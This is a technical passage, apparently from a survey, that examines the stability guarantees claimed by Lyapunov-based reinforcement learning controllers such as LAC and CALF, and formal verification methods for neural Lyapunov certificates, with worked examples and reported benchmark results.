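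Other papers nevertheless repeat LAC's claim, as Unagar and colleagues did in their battery study. Kushwaha and Biron, for example, describe LAC-type methods as guaranteeing closed-loop stability. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* criticises earlier methods because they "only guarantee" that the state eventually converges. Even this is stronger than the guarantee in LAC's definition, since a cost that depends only on speed can vanish without the state converging. The paper also lists uses of learning methods "with stability guarantee" in power grids, automatic assembly and vehicle motion planning. A reader of such a list has no reason to suspect that the claimed guarantee depends on an exact average that nobody has computed.

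### Whether the constraint helps training

There is a case for these algorithms even without a certificate. A reward measures how good an outcome was, and the actor may need a long search to find behaviour that settles. A function that falls towards the target gives feedback at every step. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that their critic guides the policy towards stable behaviour, which SAC has to discover by exploring. A function can give useful guidance even if it rises at some states.

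Some of the clearest claimed benefits are in quadrotor control, but the four papers that test it report conflicting results. In Chang and Gao's tests, POLYC learned to follow a horizontal path, while LAC found no working controller. In Gill and Constantiescu's, POLYC and LPPO reached similar rewards, though LPPO got there faster, and plain PPO was only slightly behind. Zhang and colleagues found that POLYC, PPO and SAC never came within 0.2 of the reference. LAC got that close from all 100 starts, after 472 steps on average, but stayed there for only 21 steps. MSACL came within 0.01 after about 50 steps. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, however, SAC learned the task and had the highest average return in three-dimensional tracking.

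The tasks, rewards and amounts of training differ, so these results do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that such choices matter at least as much as the Lyapunov term. POLYC's results elsewhere are also mixed. It had a higher cost than LAC with α3 = 0.1 in eight of the ten tasks used to test ALAC.

The comparison by Kushwaha and Biron isolates the constraint best, because its versions share SAC's networks and settings and differ only in how they use V. Each version ran with five seeds on six tasks. On CartPole, SAC's average return was 105.8 with a standard deviation of 52, because some runs collapsed. LC-SAC did little better, at 110.2 with a deviation of 44. A simpler version, which averages all violations instead of the worst quarter, reached 131.7 with a deviation of 1, so a Lyapunov penalty made training more reliable on this task.

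The penalty reduced LC-SAC's return on the quadrotors to 8% below SAC's in two-dimensional tracking and 9% below it in both stabilisation tasks. According to the abstract, the constrained versions match or improve on SAC in stabilisation, with much less variation between runs. This is true of the simpler version on CartPole, but in two-dimensional quadrotor stabilisation SAC had a higher return than LC-SAC (123.9 against 113.1) and almost the same deviation (16 against 15).

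## Checking the decrease while the controller runs

A computer can check whether L falls at each state a run reaches, although training cannot show that L falls at every state of a region. If the check fails, another controller takes over. This can be enough for one run, but it doesn't show that L falls at states the run never visits.

### One run at a time

Suppose L is never negative, and a learned policy may act only if L has dropped by at least ν since the policy last passed this test. Otherwise a fallback controller, already known to bring the system to its target, picks the action. Each pass requires a further drop of at least ν from the starting value L(s₀), so there can be at most L(s₀)/ν passes. After the last one, the fallback acts alone and brings the system to its target.

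For the map with the trap at 1.5, let L = x² and ν = 0.1, and let the fallback halve every state. From a start at 2, the learned policy moves to 1.5, which lowers L from 4 to 2.25 and passes the test. The next step leaves the state at 1.5, so the test fails and the fallback moves the state to 0.75. L is now 0.56, and the learned policy may act again. It passes the test twice more, which brings L down to 0.035. L can then no longer drop by 0.1, so the fallback keeps control from then on.

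A passed test gives no information about the next step, so the run is safe only if the fallback works from whatever state the learned policy leaves the system in. Someone must therefore show in advance that the fallback works from every state that might come up.

### Critic as Lyapunov Function

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, build an algorithm on this argument. Its critic Q_w(s, a), with weights w, estimates the cost-to-go. The algorithm stores the weights, state and action from the last passed test, and Q† denotes the critic's value there. The fallback π₀ chooses the first action. Every later step goes as follows:

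1. The algorithm observes the state s and proposes the action a that has the lowest value under the stored weights.
2. It looks for new weights that fit the recorded costs as well as possible, subject to Q_w(s, a) ≤ Q† − ν and C_low‖s‖² ≤ Q_w(s, a) ≤ C_up‖s‖².
3. If it finds such weights, it applies a and stores the new weights, state and action.
4. If it finds none, it keeps the old stored values and applies the fallback's action π₀(s).

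None of this needs a model of the system. The search in step 2 replaces LAC's multiplier, and a large decrease at one state cannot offset a violation at another.

The theorem states that if the system has no noise and the fallback brings the state to a goal set from every starting state, then CALF does so too. As above, the number of passes is finite because Q† starts at a finite value, is never negative and drops by at least ν at each pass. From some step onwards, therefore, only the fallback π₀ acts.

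In this part of the proof, then, the decrease test only limits how often the learned policy acts. A counter could do the same. If the learned policy acted freely for 1,000 steps and π₀ then took over for good, the state would still converge, because π₀ makes the state converge from wherever it is by then. Osinenko and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their argument.

The bounds on Q_w contribute more, because they ensure that ‖s‖² is at most Q†/C_low whenever the test passes. The learned policy therefore acts only within a fixed distance of the target, and the second half of the theorem uses this to limit how far the state can stray. The definition used there still permits limited excursions from starts close to the goal. To remove them, Osinenko and colleagues suggest switching the learner off near the goal, so stability there also depends on the fallback.

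They also call Q† a multi-step Lyapunov function that falls over every stretch of a certain length. But their proof allows only finitely many drops, so Q† cannot keep falling this way forever.

### Tests on a wheeled robot

The learner's contribution is to lower the cost. Osinenko and colleagues simulated a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, with a standard parking controller as the fallback. The robot started about 1.4 metres from its target and had 30 seconds to reach it. A high-cost spot near the direct route limited its speed to 1 centimetre per second instead of 22. With 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target, at a lower cost than the parking controller, which doesn't account for the spot. CALF went around the spot in all its best episodes.

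The main comparison was with SARSA, an older algorithm that trains its critic on the actions the agent takes. Plain SARSA never reached the target. A modified version, which updates its stored weights only when the inequalities hold and has no fallback, reached it in some runs. A model predictive controller, which uses a model to plan ahead, did worse than CALF when it planned 10 steps ahead and better when it planned 15.

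In *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024) extended CALF to systems with noise and repeated the best runs on a real robot. In training with 20 seeds and 50-second episodes, CALF reached the target in all episodes, modified SARSA in about half and PPO in at most 30%. CALF's cost was close to the predictive controller's. The learning curves show the median of the best quarter of episodes, so they are a poor guide to typical costs.

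Yaremenko and colleagues describe the 100% success rate as expected, but the theorem does not predict it, because it gives no useful limit on the time needed to reach the goal. The published settings are ν = 0.000001, C_low = 0.1 and C_up = 1,000, along with an unexplained maximum of 0.1 for ν. At the start ‖s‖² is 2, so the critic's first value lies between 0.2 and 2,000. If each pass lowers the critic by only ν, even the lowest starting value allows 200,000 passes, while an episode has only 500 steps. The learned policy could therefore keep control for a whole episode without making meaningful progress toward the goal.

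The test can pass even when the robot gets no closer to its target, because the new value and the stored one can come from different weights. For example, suppose the critic is w‖s‖² and the robot stands still one metre from its target. As training lowers w from 1,000 to 0.1, the robot can pass almost a billion tests, or more than three years of tests at ten steps per second.

The critic in these tests is w₁x + w₂y + w₃ϑ, where x and y are the robot's position and ϑ is its heading. A function of this form that is positive at one state is negative at the opposite state, so no choice of weights makes it a Lyapunov function. CALF's theorem requires only a sequence of numbers that falls by ν at each pass, together with the fallback, so the critic does not have to be a Lyapunov function.

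These comparisons show that a learner with a fallback can beat the fallback alone, but they do not isolate the effect of the decrease test, because PPO and SARSA had no fallback. Testing PPO with the same parking controller taking over after a fixed time would have shown whether the decrease test itself helps.

### A decrease in every step's optimization

In an earlier method, Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, had put the decrease into the optimization that picks each action. This requires a model of the system and a control Lyapunov function V, meaning a function that some available action can lower from every state except the target. Every δ seconds, the controller chooses an action and the critic's weights together. It minimizes the critic's error under four constraints, each with a small tolerance where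 the prediction requires one:

- The new weights must not raise the critic's value at the present state.
- At the predicted next state, the critic's value must be at least V.
- Between the present state and the predicted one, the critic's value under the new weights must fall by at least δw(s)/2, where w is positive away from the target.
- At the present state, the critic's value must lie between two increasing functions of the distance to the target.

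The third constraint uses the same weights at both states, so a robot that stands still fails it. The 2020 test is stricter than CALF's in this respect.

The convergence theorem assumes that the optimization has a solution at every step until the state is very close to the target. A second theorem uses V to prove that such solutions exist, provided that the critic can reproduce V exactly. The weights that reproduce V and an action that lowers V then satisfy all four constraints together. This choice remains feasible because the second constraint keeps the critic from falling below V, so switching back to V never raises the critic's value by more than the tolerance. This guarantee, too, therefore depends on a known way to stabilize the system.

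One of the paper's assumptions cannot hold as printed. It requires the critic, a weighted sum of fixed functions, to be positive away from the target for every choice of weights, but reversing the sign of all the weights reverses the sign of the critic. Restricting the optimization to weights that give a positive critic would fix this.

The test system had three state variables and two inputs, and the critic used the four terms of V with adjustable weights. From most starting states, the method lowered the cost of reaching the target by 20% to 40% compared with a controller based on V. The method converged more slowly but used less control effort.

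*A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Yaremenko, Malaniya and Osinenko, 2022) connects this method with CALF. One of its algorithms no longer needs V and applies a stabilizing policy whenever the critic's test fails. In a brief robot test, this algorithm had an average cost of 88, compared with 252 for the stabilizing policy alone and 152 for an actor-critic method with neither the constraints nor the fallback. Learning alone therefore accounts for much of the improvement.

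### Adapting the critic in continuous time

Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, does without a fallback and without a known stabilizing controller, but needs an exact model. The critic L(s, θ) has parameters θ that change during the run, so its value changes both when the state moves and when the parameters do:

L̇ = ∇_s L · ṡ + ∇_θ L · θ̇.

The method requires L̇ ≤ −w(s) at every moment. Its projection step picks the parameter velocity closest to a preferred velocity, among those that satisfy this condition and keep θ within its permitted set. In the cart-pole tests, the preferred velocity pulls θ back to its initial value. The method does not learn from costs or stored data.

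Changing the critic's parameter θ can offset an increase in the critic's value caused by the state's motion, but only while θ can still move in the direction that lowers the critic. In Osinenko's counterexample, the system is ẋ = x + u, the critic is L = θx² with θ between 0.1 and 1, and the control is u = −2θx. At θ = 0.75, L falls at a rate of 0.75x² with θ held fixed. At θ = 0.1, the control is too weak, and L rises at a rate of 0.16x² with θ held fixed. θ cannot go lower, and raising it would make L rise faster, so no permitted rate of change in θ makes L decrease.

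The theorem therefore assumes that a suitable velocity exists at every state and parameter value in a sublevel set of L. The state then converges because the total of w along the run is at most the starting value of L. For a single run, a suitable velocity at every point along the trajectory would be enough. But knowing in advance that one exists requires a claim about states the run has not yet reached, and there is no fallback if the run reaches a point without one.

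Osinenko tested the method on a simulated cart-pole with a force limit of 12 newtons. The critic had 101 adjustable parameters, and the controller updated its force every 2 milliseconds. The controller brought the pole upright and kept it there from all 600 random starts, 200 of which had the pole hanging almost straight down. It also passed the numerical decrease checks in every run. A failure rate above 0.5% is therefore unlikely for starts drawn in the same way.

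The comparison with a nonlinear model predictive controller used 100 of the near-hanging starts. The computing times come from a separate benchmark on six starts.

| | Adaptive critic | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from which the pole settled | 100 | 100 |
| Median cost | 1,209 | 420 |
| Median settling time | 8.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Median peak cart displacement | 6.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Computing time per simulated second | 0.23 s | 0.38 s |
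| Slowest update, after start-up | 4.9 ms | 431 ms |
| Time between updates | 2 ms | 100 ms |

The critic's controller needed less computing time than the predictive controller but did worse on all three measures of control quality. Its higher value on the cost function is unsurprising, since only the predictive controller is designed to minimize that function. Both controllers' computations sometimes took longer than the time between updates, and the simulation did not include this delay.

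A variant with updates every 4 milliseconds and a changed control penalty passed all 20 development starts. In the next set, one of 300 sampled runs violated the decrease condition, although the pole still settled. One of 200 continuous-time runs reached a point where no permitted parameter velocity existed. Osinenko also proved that such a velocity always exists, but only within a distance of about 0.00000003 from the upright position. The evidence for the swing-up itself is entirely numerical.

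### Noise, prediction and the limits of the fallback

CALF tests the state after each action, so a harmful action has already had its effect when the test fails. The TurtleBot moves at most 2.2 centimetres between tests, which is usually harmless. A fast drone close to a wall might hit it before the next test. CALF's theorem also covers only discrete time steps, not the motion between them.

The 2020 method tests an action before applying it, so it has to predict the next state. Its simple prediction assumes that the velocity stays constant for δ seconds, which gives an error proportional to δ². Since the required decrease is proportional to δ, a short enough interval makes the error unimportant. The interval must be shorter if the guarantee is to reach closer to the target, because w shrinks there. If w(s) = ‖s‖² and the system's other constants multiply to 1, the proof's condition on the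 prediction error requires δ ≤ 0.0005 seconds for a guarantee down to a distance of 0.1, and δ ≤ 0.000005 seconds for a distance of 0.01. The same proof limits how far the state can move between samples.

With noise, even an accurate prediction can miss the actual next state. Yaremenko and colleagues assume in their 2022 paper that the noise is bounded, because otherwise the state could go anywhere between two samples. Their guarantee applies only beyond a distance s* from the target, where the required rate of decrease must exceed six times the critic's steepest slope times the greatest speed at which noise can push the state. For a slope of 2, a noise speed of 0.01 and a required rate of x² at distance x, s* is about 0.35. They prove that the state comes within s* of the target, but not that it stays there.

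According to the 2024 theorem for noisy systems, if the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − η from every state, with η below 1, then CALF does too. Reaching the goal here means coming arbitrarily close to it, and the state may leave again. For a fallback that looks only at the current state, this assumption already implies that the fallback reaches the goal with probability 1 (η = 0). This is because its chance of eventual success never drops below 1 − η, however a run has gone so far, but by Lévy's zero-one law that chance would have to approach zero in any run that fails.

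A robot can fall over and be unable to get up, so the assumption holds only for states in which it is standing, and the conclusion can be false. Suppose the fallback has a 1% chance of failing each time it takes over, always in its first step. If it takes over 50 times during a run and hands back control each time unless the robot falls, the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The proof fails here because it groups runs by when the critic last passed its test and applies the 1% to each group. Once the robot has fallen, the critic may never pass again, so falls are overrepresented among the runs in which the fallback keeps control for good.

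Osinenko and colleagues argue that a simple working controller is often available in robotics and the hard part is finding an efficient one. A robot that can walk slowly, for example, might learn to sprint. This is a good reason to use CALF where such a controller exists, but many fallbacks work only from some states. A linear controller for a cart-pole can hold the pole up if it is nearly upright, but cannot swing it up from below. CALF's theorem does not cover such a fallback, and they refer to a separate paper for local regions of attraction. To use such a fallback, the learned policy would have to hand over control before any single action could take the state out of its region of attraction, so the user would first have to know a region in which the fallback is certain to work.

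## Verifying the decrease over a whole region

Anyone who relies on a fallback controller has to know a region in which it works, and a learned policy that runs without a fallback needs such a region even more. Verification finds one before the controller runs, by proving the pointwise decrease condition for every state of a stated region. The proof needs several things that LAC does not have:

- a model f of the closed loop, or a learned model with a bound on its error;
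- a policy and a function L that no longer change;
- a stated region B, usually a box of states around the target;
- an argument that covers all states of B, including those between test points;
- a sublevel set of L inside B that the closed loop cannot leave.

The networks that LAC trains could serve as a starting point. Someone could freeze the actor, use its mean action π(s), and take L_c(s, π(s)) as the candidate for L. But LAC's sum of squares need not be zero at the target, so this candidate could fail there before anyone checks the decrease. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* avoids the problem by building the required shape into the function:

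L(s) = |φ(s) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)s‖₁,

where φ is a neural network, R is a trained matrix and ε is a small positive number. Both terms are zero at the target, and the second is positive everywhere else, whatever the network learns. The paper treats the policy in the same way, subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the action that holds the system there. The target is then an equilibrium for every choice of weights, and only the decrease remains to be proved.

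According to the same paper, earlier verifiers proved the decrease on the whole box and then looked for the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. This demands too much, since L also has to fall at states outside the sublevel set, for which the result promises nothing. The newer condition is that every state s in B satisfies

L(s) ≥ m, or both L(f(s)) ≤ (1 − η)L(s) and f(s) in B,

for a level m and a fixed fraction η. States with L of m or more are exempt. All other states in the box stay below m and converge to the target, and a search by repeated halving finds the largest m that passes. For the rule s' = 0.9s on the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, with L the squared distance from the centre, the old method certifies the disc of radius 1, with an area of 3.14. The new one certifies the whole square. The difference mattered more for a model of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical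 plane. Under the old condition, a simple search kept finding violations throughout training, so there was never a candidate worth verifying.

### Grid points with a margin

A grid check can also prove that L decreases between grid points if the size of the decrease cannot change too quickly from one state to the next. Under the halving rule with L = x², L falls by 0.75x², and between −1 and 1 this amount changes by at most 1.5 per unit of distance. On a grid with spacing 0.01, every state is within 0.005 of a grid point, so the fall there differs from the fall at the grid point by at most 0.0075. If L falls by more than 0.0075 at a grid point, it also falls at every state within 0.005 of it. Every grid point at least 0.11 from the target meets this condition, so about 200 evaluations prove the decrease at every state between −1 and 1 that is more than 0.105 from the target.

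Near the equilibrium, the check fails even though nothing is wrong with the system, because the decrease in L gets smaller there and the margin does not shrink with it. This happens within a ball whose radius is roughly the square root of the grid spacing, so a ball ten times smaller needs a grid a hundred times finer, and no grid removes the ball completely.

Wu, Kantaros and colleagues leave such a ball out and claim only that the state enters it. Another option is a separate proof inside the ball, where the closed loop is usually almost linear and the matrix test for quadratic functions may be enough. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) similarly combines a local function near the target with a neural one for the larger region. The check can also allow a small tolerance, but then it doesn't prove convergence. The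 sample code of Li and colleagues accepts a state if L(s') − L(s) + 0.1L(s) is below 0.000001. Then L(s') is less than 0.9L(s) + 0.000001, and as long as the state stays in the box, L ends up at 0.00001 or below. For L = x², this puts the state within about 0.003 of the target, which is close enough for most purposes.

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a grid check of this kind on a learned model. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, spell out the margin for neural networks. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the expected fall at each grid point must exceed τK, with

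K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_f, L_π and L_V are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the certificate. Moving the state by τ changes the action by at most L_πτ, the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and the certificate's value at the next state by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The final "+ 1" accounts for the change in the certificate at the present state. If L_f = 1, L_π = 2 and L_V = 5, then K = 20, so an expected fall of 0.1 requires grid points within 0.005 of every state. Žikelić and colleagues penalise large Lipschitz constants during training because smoother networks allow a coarser grid.

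The main obstacle is the number of cells. A grid with spacing 0.01 on the interval from −1 to 1 in each of n dimensions has 200ⁿ cells, which is 40,000 for n = 2 and 1.6 billion for n = 4. For n = 17, the number of observations in the standard HalfCheetah task, it is about 1.3 × 10³⁹, and a computer that checked a billion cells per second would need about 4 × 10²² years to check them all.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) gets better bounds per cell by using limits on higher derivatives. These bounds take slightly more computation per cell but rule out much larger parts of the search space at once. In the halving example, if the check uses the slope of the fall at each grid point and a limit on how fast that slope changes, the same 200 points are enough to prove the decrease down to a distance of 0.015 instead of 0.105. The method requires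 functions with three continuous derivatives, which excludes the common ReLU networks because they have kinks. It also verifies the decrease only outside an excluded set.

### Solvers that return counterexamples

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides whether a formula that contains arithmetic has a solution. For a Lyapunov candidate, the formula describes a state in B, outside the small ball, from which L does not fall. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the decrease is verified. Otherwise it returns such a state as a counterexample, which is added to the training data, and the solver checks the revised networks again. This loop ends only when the solver finds a proof, and it may never end.

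Chang, Roohi and Gao trained neural controllers in this way in 2019, two years before Chang and Gao's POLYC. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* reports that the method had difficulty with more than two state variables. SMT solvers work poorly when the dynamics, the policy and L are all complicated and feed into one another. Mixed-integer solvers can handle more variables, but they need piecewise-linear dynamics. Any other system has to be approximated first, and the proof then holds for the approximation.

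SMT solvers are still used for small systems. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a quadratic function, verifies the sum with an SMT solver, and obtains considerably less conservative regions than traditional Lyapunov methods on its benchmark systems. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* does the same for stochastic systems with the solver dReal, and certifies larger regions than polynomial optimisation does. According to the paper, the main open difficulty is generating training data and verifying the result for high-dimensional systems.

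Training does not require a full solver. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* finds counterexamples by starting from random states and following the gradient towards larger violations. This search is fast and good enough to guide training, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists, so the paper runs a verifier once at the end.

Even a verifier's result depends on its code being correct. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues had reported a verified controller for PVTOL, a six-state model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* found that the verification code had missed parts of the box it was meant to check, and that after the correction the training no longer produced a controller that passed.

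### Bounds for whole boxes

The verifier in that paper is α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds a function over a whole box of states. The halving rule again shows how, with L = x² and the box from 0.3 to 0.8. The simplest method bounds L separately before and after the step. L is at least 0.09 before and at most 0.16 after, so the fall is at least −0.07, which does not rule out a rise. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest current state with the largest next state, which cannot occur together. Splitting the box at 0.55 is enough to prove a decrease, since the same calculation then gives a fall of at least 0.014 on the left half and 0.14 on the right.

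α,β-CROWN keeps track of the connection between the two quantities by using straight lines instead of single numbers. On the same box, x² lies above its tangent at the midpoint, 1.1x − 0.3025, and below the line through its endpoints, 1.1x − 0.24. The fall is x² minus a quarter of x², so it is at least

(1.1x − 0.3025) − 0.25(1.1x − 0.24) = 0.825x − 0.2425.

At x = 0.3 this is 0.005, and it is larger everywhere else in the box, so no split is needed. For a neural network, the program replaces every nonlinear operation with a line above it and a line below it, then combines these lines into one linear function that lies below the fall in L on the whole box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, and a short formula gives its value.

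If the minimum is not positive, the program splits the box and repeats the check on each part, a method called branch and bound. The linear bounds are tighter on smaller boxes, and difficult areas are split more than easy ones, whereas a grid divides every area equally. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time, which general-purpose SMT and mixed-integer solvers cannot match. The boxes cover the whole region, unlike a random sample. In the map with the trap at 1.5, any box that overlaps the trap contains a violation, so no valid bound can verify that box.

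Verification takes much longer if training has only removed individual counterexamples. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on a collection of boxes that together cover B, and the loss is mainly the computed bound on the violation in each box. After every pass through the data, the algorithm splits each box on which it cannot yet prove the condition. Another term in the loss keeps the sublevel set large, because a function L that exceeds m almost everywhere would exempt nearly all states and satisfy the condition trivially. Final verification starts from the boxes that training has already split.

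In the results table, the state size is how many numbers the verifier has to cover in total, and the last column is the certified volume divided by the volume of B.

| System | State size | Boxes visited | Verification time | Certified volume | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 12 | 1.8 s | 505 | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, looser steering limit | 2 | 60,079 | 3.0 s | 20.8 | 58% |
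| Cart-pole | 4 | 17,940 | 2.7 s | 1.35 | 8.4% |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 134,187 | 5.3 s | 12.2 | 52% |
| PVTOL | 6 | 41 million | 16 s | 47.0 | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 154 million | 49 s | 54.4 | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h | 0.0000011 | 0.1% |

This is rapid progress. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* had needed 1.1 hours to certify a region one sixteenth the size of the new one for the planar quadrotor. It had needed 8.9 hours to certify a region 1/164 the size of the new one for the version with lidar, a sensor that measures distances along six rays.

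However, the certified share of the box is small for the larger systems, partly because the largest ball that fits in a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions and only 1.6% in eight. But a controller whose certificate covers 0.1% of the box has no guarantee in the rest, even if it works there.

A failed verification is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because α,β-CROWN can return "unknown" as well as "verified" and "falsified". When training ended for the quadrotor with lidar, 6% of the boxes were still unproved. The later proof showed that the condition, which exempts states where L is m or more, held throughout those boxes. When the verifier ran without the boxes from training, it had not finished after 12 hours.

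### Expected decrease in systems with noise

In a random system the verifier has to bound an expected value at every state. Žikelić and colleagues do this for a task with a target region and an unsafe region. Their certificate is a supermartingale, meaning a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. To show that the system reaches the target region without entering the unsafe one with a probability of at least 90%, a non-negative continuous function L must satisfy three inequalities:

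- L is at most 1 at every starting state.
- L is at least 10 at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target region, wherever L is at most 10, its expected value falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 in one step.

A non-negative quantity that does not rise in expectation has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. So at most 10% of trajectories reach an unsafe state before the target region. The rest reach the target region, because L would otherwise keep falling by ε on average and become negative. For a general probability p of reaching the target region safely, the factor of 10 becomes 1/(1 − p).

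This certificate allows for noise that never stops. LAC's averaged condition fails if anything keeps disturbing the system at its target, whereas this certificate does not require L to decrease inside the target region. The theorem therefore covers reaching that region but not what happens afterwards. The theorem's probability also differs from the one Han and colleagues claimed in 2026. It refers to the noise in future runs and holds from every starting state. It involves no confidence level because the proof uses the known noise distribution instead of samples.

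Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a linear system in the plane, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, with a limit of three hours. They certified probabilities of up to 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%, respectively. They also tested an extension of an earlier certificate by Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, which first proves that the system reaches its target and only then accounts for unsafe states. This extension gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

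Another experiment started from policies that PPO had trained for only 20 iterations instead of 100. With the policy frozen, the method found no certificate in any of the three tasks before time ran out. When it could also adjust the policy, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The frozen policies were badly trained, so some may have been unsafe. But the experiment suggests that finding a certificate for a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning can be harder than training the policy and certificate together. This would also affect anyone trying to verify a finished LAC policy.

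### The size of LAC's tasks

The largest state that Shi and colleagues verify has eight variables, of which four describe a quadrotor and four are errors in the controller's estimates of them. Counting only physical state variables, the largest system they verify is a different one, with six. LAC's CartPole has four, so verifying it is feasible for someone who writes down its equations. HalfCheetah, by contrast, has 17 observations.

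Branch and bound needs far fewer boxes than a grid. An eight-dimensional grid with 200 cells per side would have 2.6 × 10¹⁸ cells, almost a billion times the number of boxes that the verifier visited for the lidar quadrotor. The number of boxes still grows quickly, by a factor of 12 to 20 per added dimension between the four-dimensional systems in the table and the eight-dimensional one. If that growth continued up to 17 dimensions at the same speed per box, verification would take between half a million and 40 million years. This estimate is very rough because the systems and boxes differ, but it shows why faster hardware alone will not be enough.

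Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they and earlier authors consider only low-dimensional systems, and that verification may be fundamentally infeasible if the dimension is too large. They suggest splitting the networks' internal activations, as well as the state, during training. Kushwaha and Biron likewise call high-dimensional and partially observed systems the main obstacle to scaling both Lyapunov and barrier methods.

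Besides having many variables, some of LAC's tasks lack the equilibrium that the discrete-time theorem requires. A robot running at 1 metre per second never comes to rest, and a gene network that follows a sine wave has a moving target. The verifier would have to use a different target set, such as all states with the right speed, or add the phase of the reference signal to the state. For the walking robots, it would also need valid bounds on what happens when a foot hits the ground.

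### Allowing L to rise for a few steps

A stable policy may fail the one-step condition because L rises at some steps. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) propose multi-step certificates, called generalized Lyapunov functions, for trained policies. The simplest version requires L to be lower after k steps than at the start, for every starting state in the region.

A made-up system in the plane moves (x, y) to (2y, 0.25x) at each step, with L = x² + y². From (0, 1) it moves to (2, 0), and L rises from 1 to 4. The next state is (0, 0.5), where L is 0.25. Two steps halve both coordinates from any start, so L drops to a quarter of its value in two steps, although it can quadruple in one.

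The multi-step condition is as strong as the usual one because it leads to an ordinary Lyapunov function. Let M(s) = L(s) + L(f(s)). In one step, M changes by L(f(f(s))) − L(s), which is negative whenever L falls over two steps. In the example, M is 1.0625x² + 5y² and falls to 0.3125x² + 4.25y². A network can therefore learn the simpler function L, since M falls at every step even when L temporarily rises.

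Unlike LAC's averaged condition, the multi-step condition compares each state only with its own successors, so a verifier still has to prove one inequality per state. The verifier has to propagate its bounds through the policy and the dynamics k times, which makes them looser. The intermediate states must also stay where the model is valid. In the example, a trajectory that starts with L just below 1 can reach a state with L close to 4.

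### From an estimated decrease to a proved one

In model-free learning, the decrease has to be estimated from data. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem for turning such an estimate into a certificate. Its method controls the distribution of the state, because an expected cost can converge while the distribution keeps oscillating. LAC's definition of stability in mean cost does not rule out this oscillation. The "state" in the theorem is therefore a list of parameters that describes the distribution, such as a mean and a standard deviation. This list changes deterministically once the action is given.

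Let D(s) be the true change in L in one step from s, and let D̂(s) be its estimate. The main argument is short:

1. The estimate shows a sufficient fall at every s in the region: D̂(s) ≤ −σ(s), where σ grows with the distance from the target.
2. The estimate is wrong by at most Δ at every s in the region.
3. Hence D(s) ≤ −σ(s) + Δ throughout the region, and L really falls wherever σ(s) exceeds Δ.

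The policy receives only an estimate of the distribution, which adds a second error term to Δ. The closed loop must also stay in the region despite these errors, and the policy and L must be held fixed. The conclusion holds with the same probability as the error bounds. If the error is constant, L is guaranteed to decrease only outside some set around the target. Convergence to the target requires errors that shrink fast enough as the state approaches it.

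The grid check has the same form, with the change in L at the nearest grid point serving as the estimate at x. For the halving rule, this estimate is wrong by at most 0.0075. The actual decrease in L, 0.75x², exceeds 0.0075 only when |x| is above 0.1, so the grid check fails in the same ball as before, where |x| is at most 0.1.

For LAC, the difficulty lies in step 2. Shen and colleagues list its kind of training among the possible sources of a policy and a candidate L, and their theorem would apply to the result given an estimate for each state and a bound on its largest error. LAC's batch average is a single number, so it does not provide an estimate for each state. Even with such an estimate, recorded transitions can be used to check its errors only at the states they visit. Bounding the error at every state requires something more, such as a Lipschitz constant together with data that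 leave no large gaps. Han and colleagues wanted to avoid checking infinitely many inequalities, but this approach still requires bounding infinitely many errors.

Shen and colleagues assume this bound rather than deriving it from data. They trained policies for HalfCheetah, one of LAC's tasks, to keep the robot's speed in a band below a limit and its torso level. Without sensor noise, the best version based on SAC kept recent speeds and angles close enough to the intended distribution at 99% of the steps from step 500 onwards. But the paper computes certificates only for a linear system with a single state variable, not for these policies. That calculation needs the true model, and the leftover sets are much larger than the sets in which the trained controllers settle.

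### The model and the real system

All these proofs concern a model. Suppose the real next state can differ from the model's by up to e, and L changes by at most M per unit of distance. If the verifier has proved L(f(s)) ≤ (1 − η)L(s), the real system satisfies only

L(s') ≤ (1 − η)L(s) + Me.

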